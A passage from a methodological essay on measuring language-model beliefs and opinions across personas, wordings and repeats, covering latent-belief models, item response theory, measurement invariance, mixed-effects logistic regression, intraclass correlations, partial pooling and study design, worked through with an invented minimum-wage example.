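The slope *β*ⱼ sets how sharply the answers switch. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely when logit(*z*) equals −*α*ⱼ/*β*ⱼ, which is a belief of 50% if *α*ⱼ is 0. In that case, a belief of 58% produces a yes-rate of 58% when the slope is 1, 83% when it is 5 and over 99% when it is 20. So the default assistant's 58% yes-rate could come from a belief of 58% or from one much closer to 50%.

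A stated probability follows a different equation:

stated probability ~ Beta(*zφ*, (1 − *z*)*φ*)

The Beta distribution covers numbers between 0 and 1. Here its average is *z*, and a larger *φ* keeps the answers closer to that average. With *z* at 0.6 and *φ* at 24, stated probabilities have a standard deviation of about 10 points. This equation also fixes the scale of *z*, so a *z* of 0.6 corresponds to an average stated probability of 60%. The last assumption is that the sixteen answers are independent once *z* is known, so they can be related only through *z*.

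Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient in an American health survey had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. Each case came with sixteen prompts. Three asked for a likelihood, one as a number, one on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice between five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

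Twelve of the decisions formed four matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. The second offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. In the third, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person. All three imply a threshold of 20% if the only goal is the best average result. The other sets had thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

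After fitting the equations on some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder tested them on new ones. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, and explained 60–90% of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one hardly improved them. For the most capable models, equations fitted to two domains and two framings of the decision also worked well on a third domain and a third framing.

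One stated probability was nearly as useful as all the other answers together, and in the best models it gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. This does not contradict Kumaran's results, because Kumaran compared stated confidence with the facts, while Smolin and Wilder compared stated probability with the model's other answers. A number that reflects what a model is ready to act on could match those answers well but the facts badly. An elicited belief is meant to summarise the model's answers, so agreement with them matters more here, and a stated probability is a good default format for a capable model.

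Models did not always make the same decision under equivalent framings. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the same choice under another description. Their answers still rose with *z*, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not hold them as probabilities. Smolin and Wilder add that the reluctance to bet could also be risk aversion. The differences between framings had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

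### Reasoning before the answer

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variance in a model's stated probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning written before them. For each of 30 cases per domain, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate passages of reasoning and stated a probability five times after each passage, giving 750 answers per model and domain. The intraclass correlation, with passages as the groups, was typically around 0.5. Probabilities stated after one passage still helped to predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than probabilities stated after the same passage as the decision.

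This affects what counts as a repeat. Suppose the stated probabilities for a claim have a standard deviation of 10 points, and half the variance comes from differences in the reasoning. If the model reasons afresh before each of 25 answers, their average has a standard error of 2 points. If all 25 answers follow the same passage of reasoning, the standard error is about 7 points when their average is used to estimate the model's overall average, because all the answers share that passage's effect.

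### What prediction leaves open

Smolin and Wilder limit their conclusions to single decisions about unknowns with two possible states, and leave longer tasks to future work. Their results also may not apply to the minimum-wage claim. The evidence differed greatly between their cases, so a good summary of it would predict many answers. The minimum-wage claim is a single case with no evidence attached, and the model's answers to it may be less orderly. Smolin and Wilder's sixteen prompts also varied the task without asking the model to adopt different personas, so the results can't show whether an owner and an organiser share a *z*.

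Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital's risk calculator that scored each patient and applied a threshold would pass the same tests, and few people would say it believed the patient was ill. Smolin and Wilder reply that their equations allow only simple, interpretable links between *z* and the answers, and that these links carry over to new domains and framings. That is a good reason to use *z* to predict and explain what a model does. It would persuade an interpretationist that the model has beliefs, but not someone who thinks belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

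### A threshold and a sensitivity for each wording

Smolin and Wilder's equation for decisions has the same form as one from *item response theory*, which psychologists have long used for exams. The theory describes the chance of a given answer in terms of a latent quantity *θ* in the respondent, such as ability, and the properties of the question. In its two-parameter version, the logit of a correct answer is *α*(*θ* − *β*). The threshold *β* is the ability at which a person has an even chance of answering correctly, so hard questions have high thresholds. The sensitivity *α*, which psychologists call discrimination, sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. Setting *θ* equal to logit(*z*) gives Smolin and Wilder's equation. PromptEval, a method for estimating scores over many prompt templates, also uses item response theory.

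The theory is helpful for agreement scales, where researchers usually assign numbers to the options by hand. In the Swiss voter questionnaire used by *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), "yes" scores 100, "rather yes" 75, "rather no" 25 and "no" 0. That assumes the step from "rather no" to "rather yes" is twice as big as the others. (One of its questions is whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage. This measures a preference, since someone can favour a minimum wage while believing that it costs jobs.)

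The *graded response model* estimates the steps instead. It gives each option above the lowest its own threshold *β*ₖ, and the logit of an answer at level *k* or higher is *α*(*θ* − *β*ₖ). *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that grade texts and images. There, *θ* is the latent quality of the graded item and stays the same across prompts, while each version of the prompt has its own thresholds *β*ₖ and sensitivity *α*.

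The same approach would work with beliefs. Suppose that *θ* is 0.6 and both wordings have a sensitivity of 2, but the threshold for "agree" or stronger is 0.5 in one wording and 1.0 in the other. The model agrees 55% of the time with the first and 31% with the second, although its belief is the same. Sensitivity matters more for firm beliefs. If *θ* is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, the model agrees 95% of the time with a sensitivity of 2 and 68% with a sensitivity of 0.5. A model with just a random effect for wording allows for different thresholds but assumes that every wording is equally sensitive.

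Asking about one claim is not enough to estimate all this. Adding 1 to *θ* and to every threshold leaves the predictions unchanged, so a strong belief looks the same as an easy question. Choi and colleagues address this by using the same prompts for many items and assuming that *θ* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also limit their variations to typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, because they consider rephrasing whole sentences to create a new measuring instrument. By that standard, wordings A, B and C of the minimum-wage question are three instruments, and a researcher should check that they measure the same thing before averaging the answers.

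Wachter and colleagues used item response theory to separate refusal from opinion. They wrote 105 political statements and collected open-ended replies from ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama model, and versions of each that they had trained to be liberal or conservative. Another model sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The first stage of their analysis estimates whether a model answers, and the second places its answers on a scale from left to right. ChatGPT avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time and the original Llama model 55.02%, while the rates for the politically trained versions ranged from 0.42% to 12.56%. They concluded that earlier studies had mistaken avoidance for ideology.

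The two-stage design is worth copying, but the estimates are less reliable. ChatGPT's position on the left–right scale depends on the roughly 7% of its replies in which it took a side. The analysis also mistakenly counts 105 replies from each of six models as 630 respondents, even though replies from the same model aren't independent. Wachter and colleagues call the study a pilot, and the models they tested are now old.

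### When a persona changes the question

A wording's threshold and sensitivity should be the same for every persona, and the minimum-wage table allows a rough check. If so, the logits for wordings B and C both rise linearly with *θ*, and the personas should fall on a straight line when one logit is plotted against the other. The line through the union organiser and the restaurant owner predicts that the default assistant, with a yes-rate of 22% in wording C, will have a yes-rate of about 29% in wording B. Its actual rate was 58%. The gap is far too large to be chance, so at least one wording works differently for at least one persona, but three personas are too few to show which.

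Psychologists call the missing property *measurement invariance*. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems human tests, explains that it means the questions measure the same thing in every group. Two respondents with the same *θ* should have the same chance of each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without invariance, a difference in scores could reflect a difference in belief or in what the questions measured. In one weaker form, sensitivities are equal across groups but thresholds are not. A researcher can then compare how far new evidence moves two personas on the latent scale, but not where they started.

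A persona can easily change how a model interprets a question. A model told to be a restaurant owner may take "employment there" to mean jobs in restaurants, and one told to be a union organiser may treat "Do you agree?" as a test of loyalty. The 55-point gap between the two personas would then arise partly because they were answering different questions. Even translation can have this effect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites differences of 5–20% between the scores for translated versions of the same question.

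*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls invariance tests for personas "both trivial and irrelevant" as a measure of how well a model simulates people, and points out that human data often fail them too. That is a reasonable objection to using the tests to grade a model. But when personas fail the tests, their scores still aren't comparable, and the same is true of human groups.

A more specific question leaves less room for reinterpretation. An example is "If a city raises its minimum wage by 10%, will the total number of jobs there, in all industries, be lower two years later than it would otherwise have been?" The researcher can also add *anchor* questions, on which the personas have no reason to disagree, such as whether one river is longer than another. These should be hard enough that the model is unsure of the answer. If the owner also says "yes" to these more often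 than the organiser, some of the gap on wages probably comes from a general tendency to say "yes". Anchors can't reveal a change of meaning that affects only the wage question, so it also helps to ask each persona to explain the claim in its own words. If the explanations differ, the researcher can still report each persona's yes-rate, but should not treat the gap between the rates as a difference in belief.

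## Writing down the model, with a worked example

A yes-or-no answer has only two possible values, so the probability of "yes" is all there is to model. For persona *i* and wording *j*, call that probability *p*ᵢⱼ. The basic equation is

logit *p*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *w*ᵢⱼ

The first term, *μ*, is the overall mean in logits. The persona deviation *u*ᵢ is how far persona *i* is above or below that mean whatever the wording, and the wording deviation *v*ⱼ is how far wording *j* shifts every persona. The interaction *w*ᵢⱼ is the remaining deviation specific to persona *i* with wording *j*. Suppose *μ* is 0.8, the restaurant owner persona has a deviation of +1.2, and wording B has a deviation of +0.4. Their interaction is −0.1, because B raises the owner's logits slightly less than it raises those of other personas. The sum is 2.3 logits, which is a yes-rate of 91%.

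The equation also says where the deviations come from. Each *u* is a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and so is each *v* and each *w*, but the three distributions have different spreads. The study therefore estimates only four numbers, the mean and three standard deviations, whether it uses ten personas or a thousand. In the notation of lme4, a widely used free package for the statistical language R, the model is

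yes ~ 1 + (1 | persona) + (1 | wording) + (1 | persona:wording)

where "1" stands for an intercept and the bar means "one for each".

Unlike a model for reaction times or prices, this one has no term for random noise at the end, as *Mixed-effects logistic regression*, a chapter of a linguistics textbook, points out. The randomness comes from the software drawing "yes" with probability *p*ᵢⱼ, which alone determines how much the answers vary.

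Leaving out the interaction changes what the other terms mean. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) fitted a crossed model to sentiment scores for 12,933 chatbot answers about companies, with terms for company, language, provider and prompt but no interactions. The residual accounted for 69% of the variance. Żatuchin warns against treating this as noise between repeats, because it also includes any tendency of one provider to treat one company differently. Separating an interaction from chance requires repeats within each combination.

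### A sample of wordings is not all wordings

The equation treats wordings as random effects, but a researcher could instead treat them as fixed effects, giving each wording its own coefficient without assuming that the coefficients come from a common distribution. *Statistical inferences*, an online text for linguists, describes the choice as one between narrow inference, about the groups in the study, and broad inference, about the larger set they represent. A company that deploys exactly three personas wants narrow inference about those three. Researchers are rarely interested in wordings A, B and C themselves, so for wordings they usually want broad inference.

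Treating a sample of wordings as fixed is the mistake that Herbert Clark criticised in 1973 and named the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model agrees more readily with a claim about the minimum wage when it mentions "losing jobs" than when it mentions "lower employment". She writes three wordings of each kind, asks each one thousands of times across many personas, and finds a gap of eight percentage points with a tiny standard error. That standard error allows only for randomness in the answers, not for variation between wordings. If the wordings have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the averages of two sets of three will differ with a standard deviation of 0.41 logits even when the phrase makes no difference. At a yes-rate near 69%, that is about nine points. Her gap could easily have come from her choice of six sentences, and a colleague who wrote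 six others might well find the reverse.

Baayen and colleagues argue that this applies to almost any study of language because words combine without limit, so a list of sentences is nearly always a sample from a larger set. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. Analyses that treated only participants or only words as random produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.

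A recent dispute about mathematical reasoning depends on the same point. The GSM-Symbolic study made 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics questions by changing names and numbers, and reported that 25 language models did worse on the variants. It presented this as evidence that the models could not really reason. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of those models using an equation much like the one above, with a fixed effect for original versus variant and a random intercept for each of the 100 questions. Only eight models performed significantly differently on the variants. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the difference remained significant for only four models.

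With only 100 original questions, a modest drop would be hard to detect, so a result that misses significance is not evidence of no drop. A decline in so many models could still be a coincidence, because every model answered the same questions. If the originals happened to be easy for their type, all the models would show the decline together.

The same reasoning applies to repeats. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that using one answer to represent a prompt is a similar error, because the analysis then counts chance differences as effects of the prompt.

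Prompts are not always treated as random effects, though. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) looked for prompts that make language models better at recommending products, so it gave each prompt a fixed coefficient and treated the language models and users as random. Fixed coefficients suit that purpose because someone will pick one of those prompts and use it.

The number of units also matters. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five independent language models as descriptive and not generalising beyond those models. Treating three wordings as fixed is acceptable as long as the conclusion is only about those three.

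### The worked example

Suppose a larger study tests another language model on the minimum-wage claim, using many personas and a dozen or more wordings. The fitted mean is 0.8 logits, and the standard deviations are 1.0 for personas, 0.5 for wordings and 0.4 for their interaction. These figures are also invented.

In a typical context, where all three deviations are zero, the logit is 0.8. Undoing the logit gives

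*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69

so the model answers "yes" 69% of the time.

In a normal distribution, 95% of draws fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. So in a typical wording, 95% of personas have logits between 0.8 − 1.96 = −1.16 and 0.8 + 1.96 = 2.76, or yes-rates between 24% and 94%. *Mixed-effects logistic regression* does the same calculation for an experiment on where speakers put the stress in a sentence. The mean was −1.14 logits and the standard deviation between speakers was 0.41, so 95% of speakers shifted the stress between 12% and 42% of the time. A range of percentages is easier to understand than a standard deviation in logits. Here it shows that some personas mostly reject the claim and others nearly always accept it, which the 69% alone doesn't show.

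Calculating the intraclass correlation requires a variance for the chance variation in answers, which the equation doesn't include. The usual solution is to assume that each answer depends on a hidden score, equal to the context's logit plus random noise, and that the model answers "yes" when the score is above zero. For this to give the right yes-rate in every context, the noise has to follow the standard logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. Epidemiologists use the same figure. For example, *Analysis of factors associated with the first lumpy skin disease outbreaks*, a study of cattle herds in Thailand, divides the variance between districts by the sum of that variance and π²/3.

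| Source | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 1.0 | 1.00 | 21% |
| Wording | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Persona by wording | 0.4 | 0.16 | 3% |
| Chance | 1.81 | 3.29 | 70% |
| Total | | 4.70 | |

The persona ICC is 1.00 / 4.70, or about 0.21. This is the correlation between the hidden scores of two answers from the same persona in different wordings. Two answers from the same persona in the same wording share all three deviations, so the correlation between their hidden scores is 1.41 / 4.70 = 0.30.

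Personas make a large difference here, with a range from 24% to 94%, even though the ICC is only 0.21. The ICC is low because it describes single answers, which also vary by chance. If we leave out that chance variation, personas account for 1.00 / 1.41, or 71%, of the variance between contexts.

The ICC depends on which definition is used. *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) also describes a version in which the chance variance is 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is never below 4. With an average yes-rate of 65%, the chance variance is 4.4 and the ICC falls to 0.17. The ICC would be about 0.15 if calculated directly on answers coded 0 and 1, as the 0.27 for single answers in the nine-context table was. All of these definitions are valid, but readers need to know which one each study used to compare ICCs between studies.

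A share also depends on the total variance, so it can change when the component it describes has not. When Żatuchin left out the answers in English, the variance between companies fell by almost half, but its share rose from 1.5% to 2.2% because the total fell by a larger proportion. It is safer to publish the variances alongside the shares.

### The typical belief and the average belief

The 69% is the yes-rate in the median context, and the average yes-rate over contexts is about 65%.

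We can see why by comparing two personas in a typical wording, one a standard deviation above the mean and one a standard deviation below. Their logits are 1.8 and −0.2, which average 0.8 (a yes-rate of 69%). Their yes-rates are 86% and 45%, which average 65.5%. Going up one logit from 69% adds 17 points, because the rate nears its ceiling, while going down one removes 24. In general, the average of a curved function is not the function of the average, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that back-transforming the mean gives the median of the outcome. Half of all contexts have a yes-rate above 69% and half below, but those below are further away on average.

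No exact formula gives the average for a logit model. The most reliable method is to simulate it, by drawing many sets of deviations, turning each total into a yes-rate and averaging the results. An approximation by Zeger and colleagues shrinks the mean before converting it:

average ≈ logit⁻¹( *μ* / √(1 + 0.346 *σ*²) )

where *σ*² is the total variance between contexts. Here that is 1.41, so the square root is 1.22, the shrunken mean is 0.66 and the average comes out at 65.8%, or about 66%. Numerical integration gives 65.2%. If only the persona varied and the wording stayed typical, the average would be 66.0%.

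A gap of four points may not matter much, but the gap grows with the spread. With a mean of 2 logits and a total standard deviation of 2, the typical yes-rate is 88% and the average is 78%. The average is always closer to 50%, and in this model it stays on the same side of 50% as the typical rate, so the choice between them affects how strongly the language model seems to lean but not in which direction.

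The population-level belief is by definition an average, so the figure to report for it is 65%. This is the share of "yes" answers someone would expect to count in contexts picked at random from the population, so it is the right number for predicting how often users will read "yes". The 69% is the model's probability of answering "yes" in a context in the middle of the population. The deviations are measured from this value, and regression software prints it in logits as the intercept. Many papers convert that intercept to a percentage and call it the average. Reporting both figures with labels, together with the range from 24% to 94%, avoids the confusion.

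### Partial pooling

The model also improves the estimates for individual personas. Suppose a retired nurse, one of the personas in the study, gave 20 answers, five to each of four wordings, and 5 of the 20 were "yes". *Regression for Linguists*, a set of course notes, distinguishes three ways to treat a case like this. *No pooling* uses only the nurse's own answers, which gives 25%. *Complete pooling* ignores the differences between personas and gives the nurse the same 69% as everyone else. *Partial pooling* combines these two estimates according to how reliable each is.

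The nurse's raw logit is ln(5/15) = −1.10. This could differ from her true position in a typical wording, both by chance and because she may react in her own way to these four wordings. Chance gives a logit based on *n* answers a variance of roughly 1 / (*np*(1 − *p*)), which here is 1 / (20 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.27. The interaction variance is 0.16, and averaging over four wordings reduces it to 0.04. Suppose for now that we already know the general effects of the four wordings from the other personas' answers, and that these effects cancel out. The error variance is then 0.27 + 0.04 = 0.31.

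Before looking at the nurse's answers, the researcher already knew something about her: she comes from a population with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.00. So there are two estimates of the same quantity, −1.10 with a variance of 0.31 and 0.8 with a variance of 1.00. The combination with the smallest expected squared error weights each by the inverse of its variance, and the weight on the nurse's own answers is

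*λ* = 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.31) = 0.77

Her estimated logit is 0.77 × (−1.10) + 0.23 × 0.8, or about −0.65, which corresponds to a yes-rate of 34%. The 95% interval is 17% to 57%, compared with 10% to 50% for the raw estimate.

If the effects of the four wordings were unknown, the error variance would rise by 0.25 / 4 and the estimate would be 36%. With an unlimited number of answers in the same four wordings, the estimate would be 26%. Partial pooling also gives a finite estimate when the raw logit is infinite. A persona that answers "no" 20 times out of 20 has a raw yes-rate of 0% and a logit of minus infinity, but its most probable yes-rate under the full model is about 14%.

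The pull towards the mean is called *shrinkage*. *Stein's Paradox and What Partial Pooling Can Do For You* (2019), a tutorial by a statistics blogger, illustrates it with a baseball example, in which Bradley Efron and Carl Morris estimated players' abilities from their 1970 batting averages. Shrunken estimates were more accurate overall than the players' own averages. A player who leads the table after a few weeks is usually good but has usually been lucky too, so his average tends to overstate his ability.

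Shrinkage reduces the total error across personas, but it can make the estimate worse for a persona that really is unusual. It also assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes the persona from the rest. That is reasonable for a nurse among plumbers and teachers, but much harder to defend for the default assistant, which a developer has trained at length to behave in a particular way. A researcher who cares most about the assistant should give it its own fixed effect, so that its estimate isn't pulled towards those of the invented personas, and collect enough answers from it to estimate that effect well.

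As Baayen and colleagues explain, the software first estimates the spreads and then uses them to calculate each unit's deviation. The deviations are not parameters of the model, and a poor estimate of the spread makes the individual estimates worse too. If the study had put the standard deviation between personas at 0.3 instead of 1.0, it would have moved the nurse's estimate most of the way to 69%.

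### Crossed and nested terms

Personas and wordings are crossed in the worked example. Wording B is the same sentence for the nurse and the restaurant owner, so it makes sense to give it one deviation that applies to both. Other units belong to a single group. If a model writes five passages of reasoning as the nurse and five as the owner, the first passage in each set shares only its number with the other. Passages are therefore *nested* in contexts, and the equation has a term for each passage within its context but none for "first passages" in general. Descriptions of a persona are nested too, since "You own a small restaurant" and "You run a family bistro" both describe the owner.

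Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, use a nested model to find out whether language models respond to what people want or to how they phrase it. They call the underlying request the *intent*. Their equation for a numerical answer is

*y*ᵢₚₖ = *μ* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢₚ + *ε*ᵢₚₖ

where *i* is the intent, *p* is a phrasing of it and *k* is a repeat. The phrasing term carries both letters because each phrasing belongs to one intent. A model that understands people should have a large variance for *u* and a small one for *v*.

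Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write 24 questions in each of five areas, including transport and personal finance. The questions asked for rough estimates, such as how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge in an hour. Each had a blank with twelve possible fillings, such as different times of day, and each filling gave the question a different intent. To get ten phrasings, they translated the question through two other languages and back into English, then kept a varied selection. Two people checked 200 of these against the originals. One judged that 95% had kept their meaning, and the other 91%. Five open models from the Llama and Gemma families then each answered every combination 25 times, giving nearly 1.8 million answers.

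Averaged over the five models, 39% of the variance came from intent, 16% from phrasing and 46% from repeats. Intent accounted for about 20% in the two small Llama models and about 50% in the three larger models. Some questions differed greatly from these averages. On one about the hours a city department spends each month coordinating events, phrasing accounted for 69% of the variance and intent for 16%. Some phrasings drew answers around 40 hours and others drew many above 100.

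The two small models also scored better on the share of prompt-related variance that came from intent instead of phrasing. Kunievsky and Evans caution against taking that as evidence of understanding. Those models barely responded to the prompt, so there was little variance of either kind.

The study could have used a crossed model because each of its ten phrasings was a template that took all twelve fillings, so the same phrasings recurred across intents. A crossed model separates a phrasing's shared effect on all intents from its specific effect on each one, while a nested term for phrasing adds the two together. In the minimum-wage example, nesting wordings in personas would give a single variance of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. That is enough to measure how much phrasing matters, but it can't show whether one wording raises every persona's yes-rate. A researcher needs to know that before dropping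 the wording or correcting for it.

### More claims and more language models

With a single claim, a persona's deviation has two possible meanings. The restaurant owner may be 1.2 logits above the mean because the character believes minimum wages cost jobs, or because it says "yes" to most things. Adding claims separates them. For claim *k*, the equation becomes

logit *p*ᵢⱼₖ = *μ* + *c*ₖ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + (*cu*)ᵢₖ + (*cv*)ⱼₖ + (*uv*)ᵢⱼ + (*cuv*)ᵢⱼₖ

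where each bracket is one interaction term. The claim's own term, *c*ₖ, shows how widely the personas accept that claim. The persona term *u*ᵢ now holds only what the persona does across all the claims, which is mostly a habit of answering if the list balances each claim with its opposite. The owner's particular view of the minimum wage has moved into the claim-by-persona term. An owner at +1.2 might turn out to have a general deviation of +0.3 and a specific one of +0.9.

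Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, made this separation for language models instead of personas. Ten open models rated over 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality, with five repeats for each word. The equation had terms for the word, the model, their interaction and the repeat. On average, 32% of the variance came from the word, meaning that the models agreed about it, and 17% came from the word-by-model interaction. The interaction's share ranged from 5% for pleasantness to 34% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. To check that the interaction was real, they fitted the full equation to data simulated without it, and the estimated interaction never exceeded 0.033% of the variance.

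A study that compares language models on one claim can add a term for the language model in the same way, but it should not assume that the spreads are the same for every model. The two language models that averaged 45% on the minimum wage show why. One varied across personas and the other was constant, so a shared persona variance would be too small for the first and too large for the second. Długosz and colleagues fitted their equation separately for each language model, which is the simplest solution when there is plenty of data for each one.

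### Persona attributes and varying slopes

Some of the variation between personas has an obvious source. Suppose that half the personas in the worked example are employers and half are employees. The researcher can code employers as *x* = +½ and employees as −½ and add a fixed effect:

logit *p*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *γx*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *w*ᵢⱼ

If *γ* is 1.2, a typical employer has a logit of 1.4 and says "yes" 80% of the time, and a typical employee has a logit of 0.2 and says "yes" 55% of the time. The averages are about 76% and 54%, so the gap between typical personas is again somewhat larger than the gap between averages, which is what a user would notice. The attribute accounts for *γ*²/4 = 0.36 of the original persona variance of 1.00. The remaining 0.64 is the variance within each group.

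This also changes the ICC. Nakagawa and colleagues call an ICC *adjusted* when it leaves out the variance that fixed effects explain. The adjusted persona ICC is 0.64 / 4.34, or 0.15, down from 0.21, though the language model's answers are the same. The attribute also changes partial pooling, because the estimate for an employer now moves towards other employers.

The effect of a change in the prompt may itself vary between personas. Let *T* be 1 when the prompt includes a short article arguing that minimum wages do not cost jobs, and 0 when it doesn't. The equation is then

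logit *p*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + (*β* + *b*ᵢ)*T* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *w*ᵢⱼ

*β* is the article's average effect, and *b*ᵢ is the difference between persona *i*'s effect and that average, which statisticians call a random slope. Suppose *β* is −0.6 and the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.8. The article then lowers agreement on average, but about 23% of personas agree more after reading it. An equation with only the average effect would not show this. It would also overstate how precisely the study measured *β*, for the same reason that the researcher with six wordings overstated her eight-point gap.

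A slope can vary only across units observed at more than one value of the predictor. Every persona can answer both with and without the article, so the article's effect can vary by persona. No persona is both an employer and an employee, so the effect of employer status can't vary by persona, though it can vary by wording.

Advice on how many random slopes to include varies in strictness. *Mixed-effects logistic regression* says never to report a model whose only random effects are intercepts. Such a model can miss variation like that in the paper's own example, where the main effect varied considerably between sentences (a standard deviation of 1.27 logits) but hardly at all between speakers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends slopes where the condition varies within a unit, unless the software then fails to reach a solution. Small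 studies often have too little data to estimate these slopes. In a teaching example by Baayen and colleagues with three participants, the software estimated a correlation of −1.00 between intercepts and slopes, although their correlation in the data was −0.71. Baayen and colleagues took the perfect correlation as a sign that the model had too many terms, and removed some.

### Agreement scales and stated probabilities

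For a five-point agreement scale, the same deviations go into the graded response model, with an equal sensitivity for every wording:

logit Pr(answer ≥ *k*) = *μ* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *w*ᵢⱼ − *κ*ₖ

The thresholds are now *κ*ₖ. Setting the threshold for "agree" to 0 fixes the scale's zero point and preserves the meaning of *μ*, so with a mean of 0.8 a typical context still produces "agree" or stronger 69% of the time. If the threshold for "strongly agree" is 1.7, the logit for that answer is −0.9, which gives 29%, and plain "agree" gets the other 40%. This version assumes that a wording moves all the thresholds together, which would be false for a wording that made the model avoid both extremes.

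Kunievsky and Evans handle scales differently in a side experiment, where models approved or rejected loans and rated applicants' risk from 1 to 5. Instead of variance, they use *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is, and divide it into a part due to the applicant, a part due to the phrasing and a remainder. This works for categories with no order, such as holiday destinations. It loses information about risk ratings, because entropy is the same whether answers split evenly between 3 and 4 or between 3 and 1. They also estimate probabilities directly from the frequencies in 25 answers per prompt. Small samples make answers look more predictable than they are, and the method will attribute some of that false predictability to phrasing.

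For stated probabilities from 0 to 100%, the simplest version drops the logit and adds a noise term:

*y*ᵢⱼᵣ = *μ* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *w*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼᵣ

Here *r* counts the repeats. The typical and average beliefs are now the same because the equation is linear, and the study estimates the variance due to chance from the data instead of fixing it at 3.29. However, the equation can predict impossible values such as 108%. Smolin and Wilder's Beta distribution avoids this, with the original equation now giving the logit of its mean. That distribution cannot produce answers of exactly 0 or 100%, so if the language model often gives them, the statistical model needs an extra term for the probability of an extreme answer.

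How much the assumption of a normal distribution matters depends on the shape of the data. Kunievsky and Evans refitted their model with two distributions that allow more outliers than the normal does, and the share of variance due to intent stayed between 39% and 45%. In Żatuchin's data, 92% of the sentiment scores were exactly zero, which no normal distribution describes well. Language models that tend to answer with a few round numbers, or that answer 100 nearly every time as Gemma 4 31B did in Kumaran's test, produce data closer to Żatuchin's. For these models, asking a yes-or-no question many times may be a better measurement.

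## Choosing which contexts to sample, and how many

A researcher can use the variance components from one study to predict how precise a different study would be. Suppose she returns to the minimum-wage claim and this time asks for a probability from 0 to 100%. A pilot study gives a mean of 66, with standard deviations of 15 points between personas, 8 between wordings, 6 for their interaction and 15 between repeats. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) She can collect 200 answers in the main study and has to decide how many personas, wordings and repeats to use.

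### What 200 answers are worth

One plan is to combine ten personas with five wordings and ask four times in each of the 50 contexts. Each source of variation averages out only over the number of separate draws from it, which is ten for personas, five for wordings, 50 for the interaction and 200 for chance. The variance of the overall average is therefore

15²/10 + 8²/5 + 6²/50 + 15²/200 = 22.5 + 12.8 + 0.7 + 1.1 = 37.1

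The standard error is the square root of this, 6.1 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 54 to 78. If she treated the 200 answers as independent, she would divide the total variance of 550 by 200 and get a standard error of 1.7 points, with an interval from 63 to 69. This calculation would be correct only if every answer came from a new persona in a new wording.

| Personas | Wordings | Repeats | Answers | Standard error |
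|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 200 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 40 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 200 | 5.1 |
| 25 | 8 | 1 | 200 | 4.3 |

Collecting ten times as many repeats hardly helps, because chance contributes only 3% of the variance in the original plan. Spreading the same 200 answers over more personas and wordings helps much more, and 25 personas by 8 wordings is about the best fully crossed design. Yes-or-no answers vary more by chance, with a standard deviation of about 44 points here, but using them would raise the standard error of the original plan only to 6.8.

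Some studies follow this logic and ask each question only once. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models refuse requests that would shift power from one party to another, and sent each of 20,664 requests to each model once. Repeats are worth the extra requests when the chance variation is itself of interest. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 100 personas, 30 questions and ten repeats, or 30,000 requests per model, and estimates the spread within each persona as well as its average. It calculates margins of error by resampling the personas, which accounts for there being only 100 of them.

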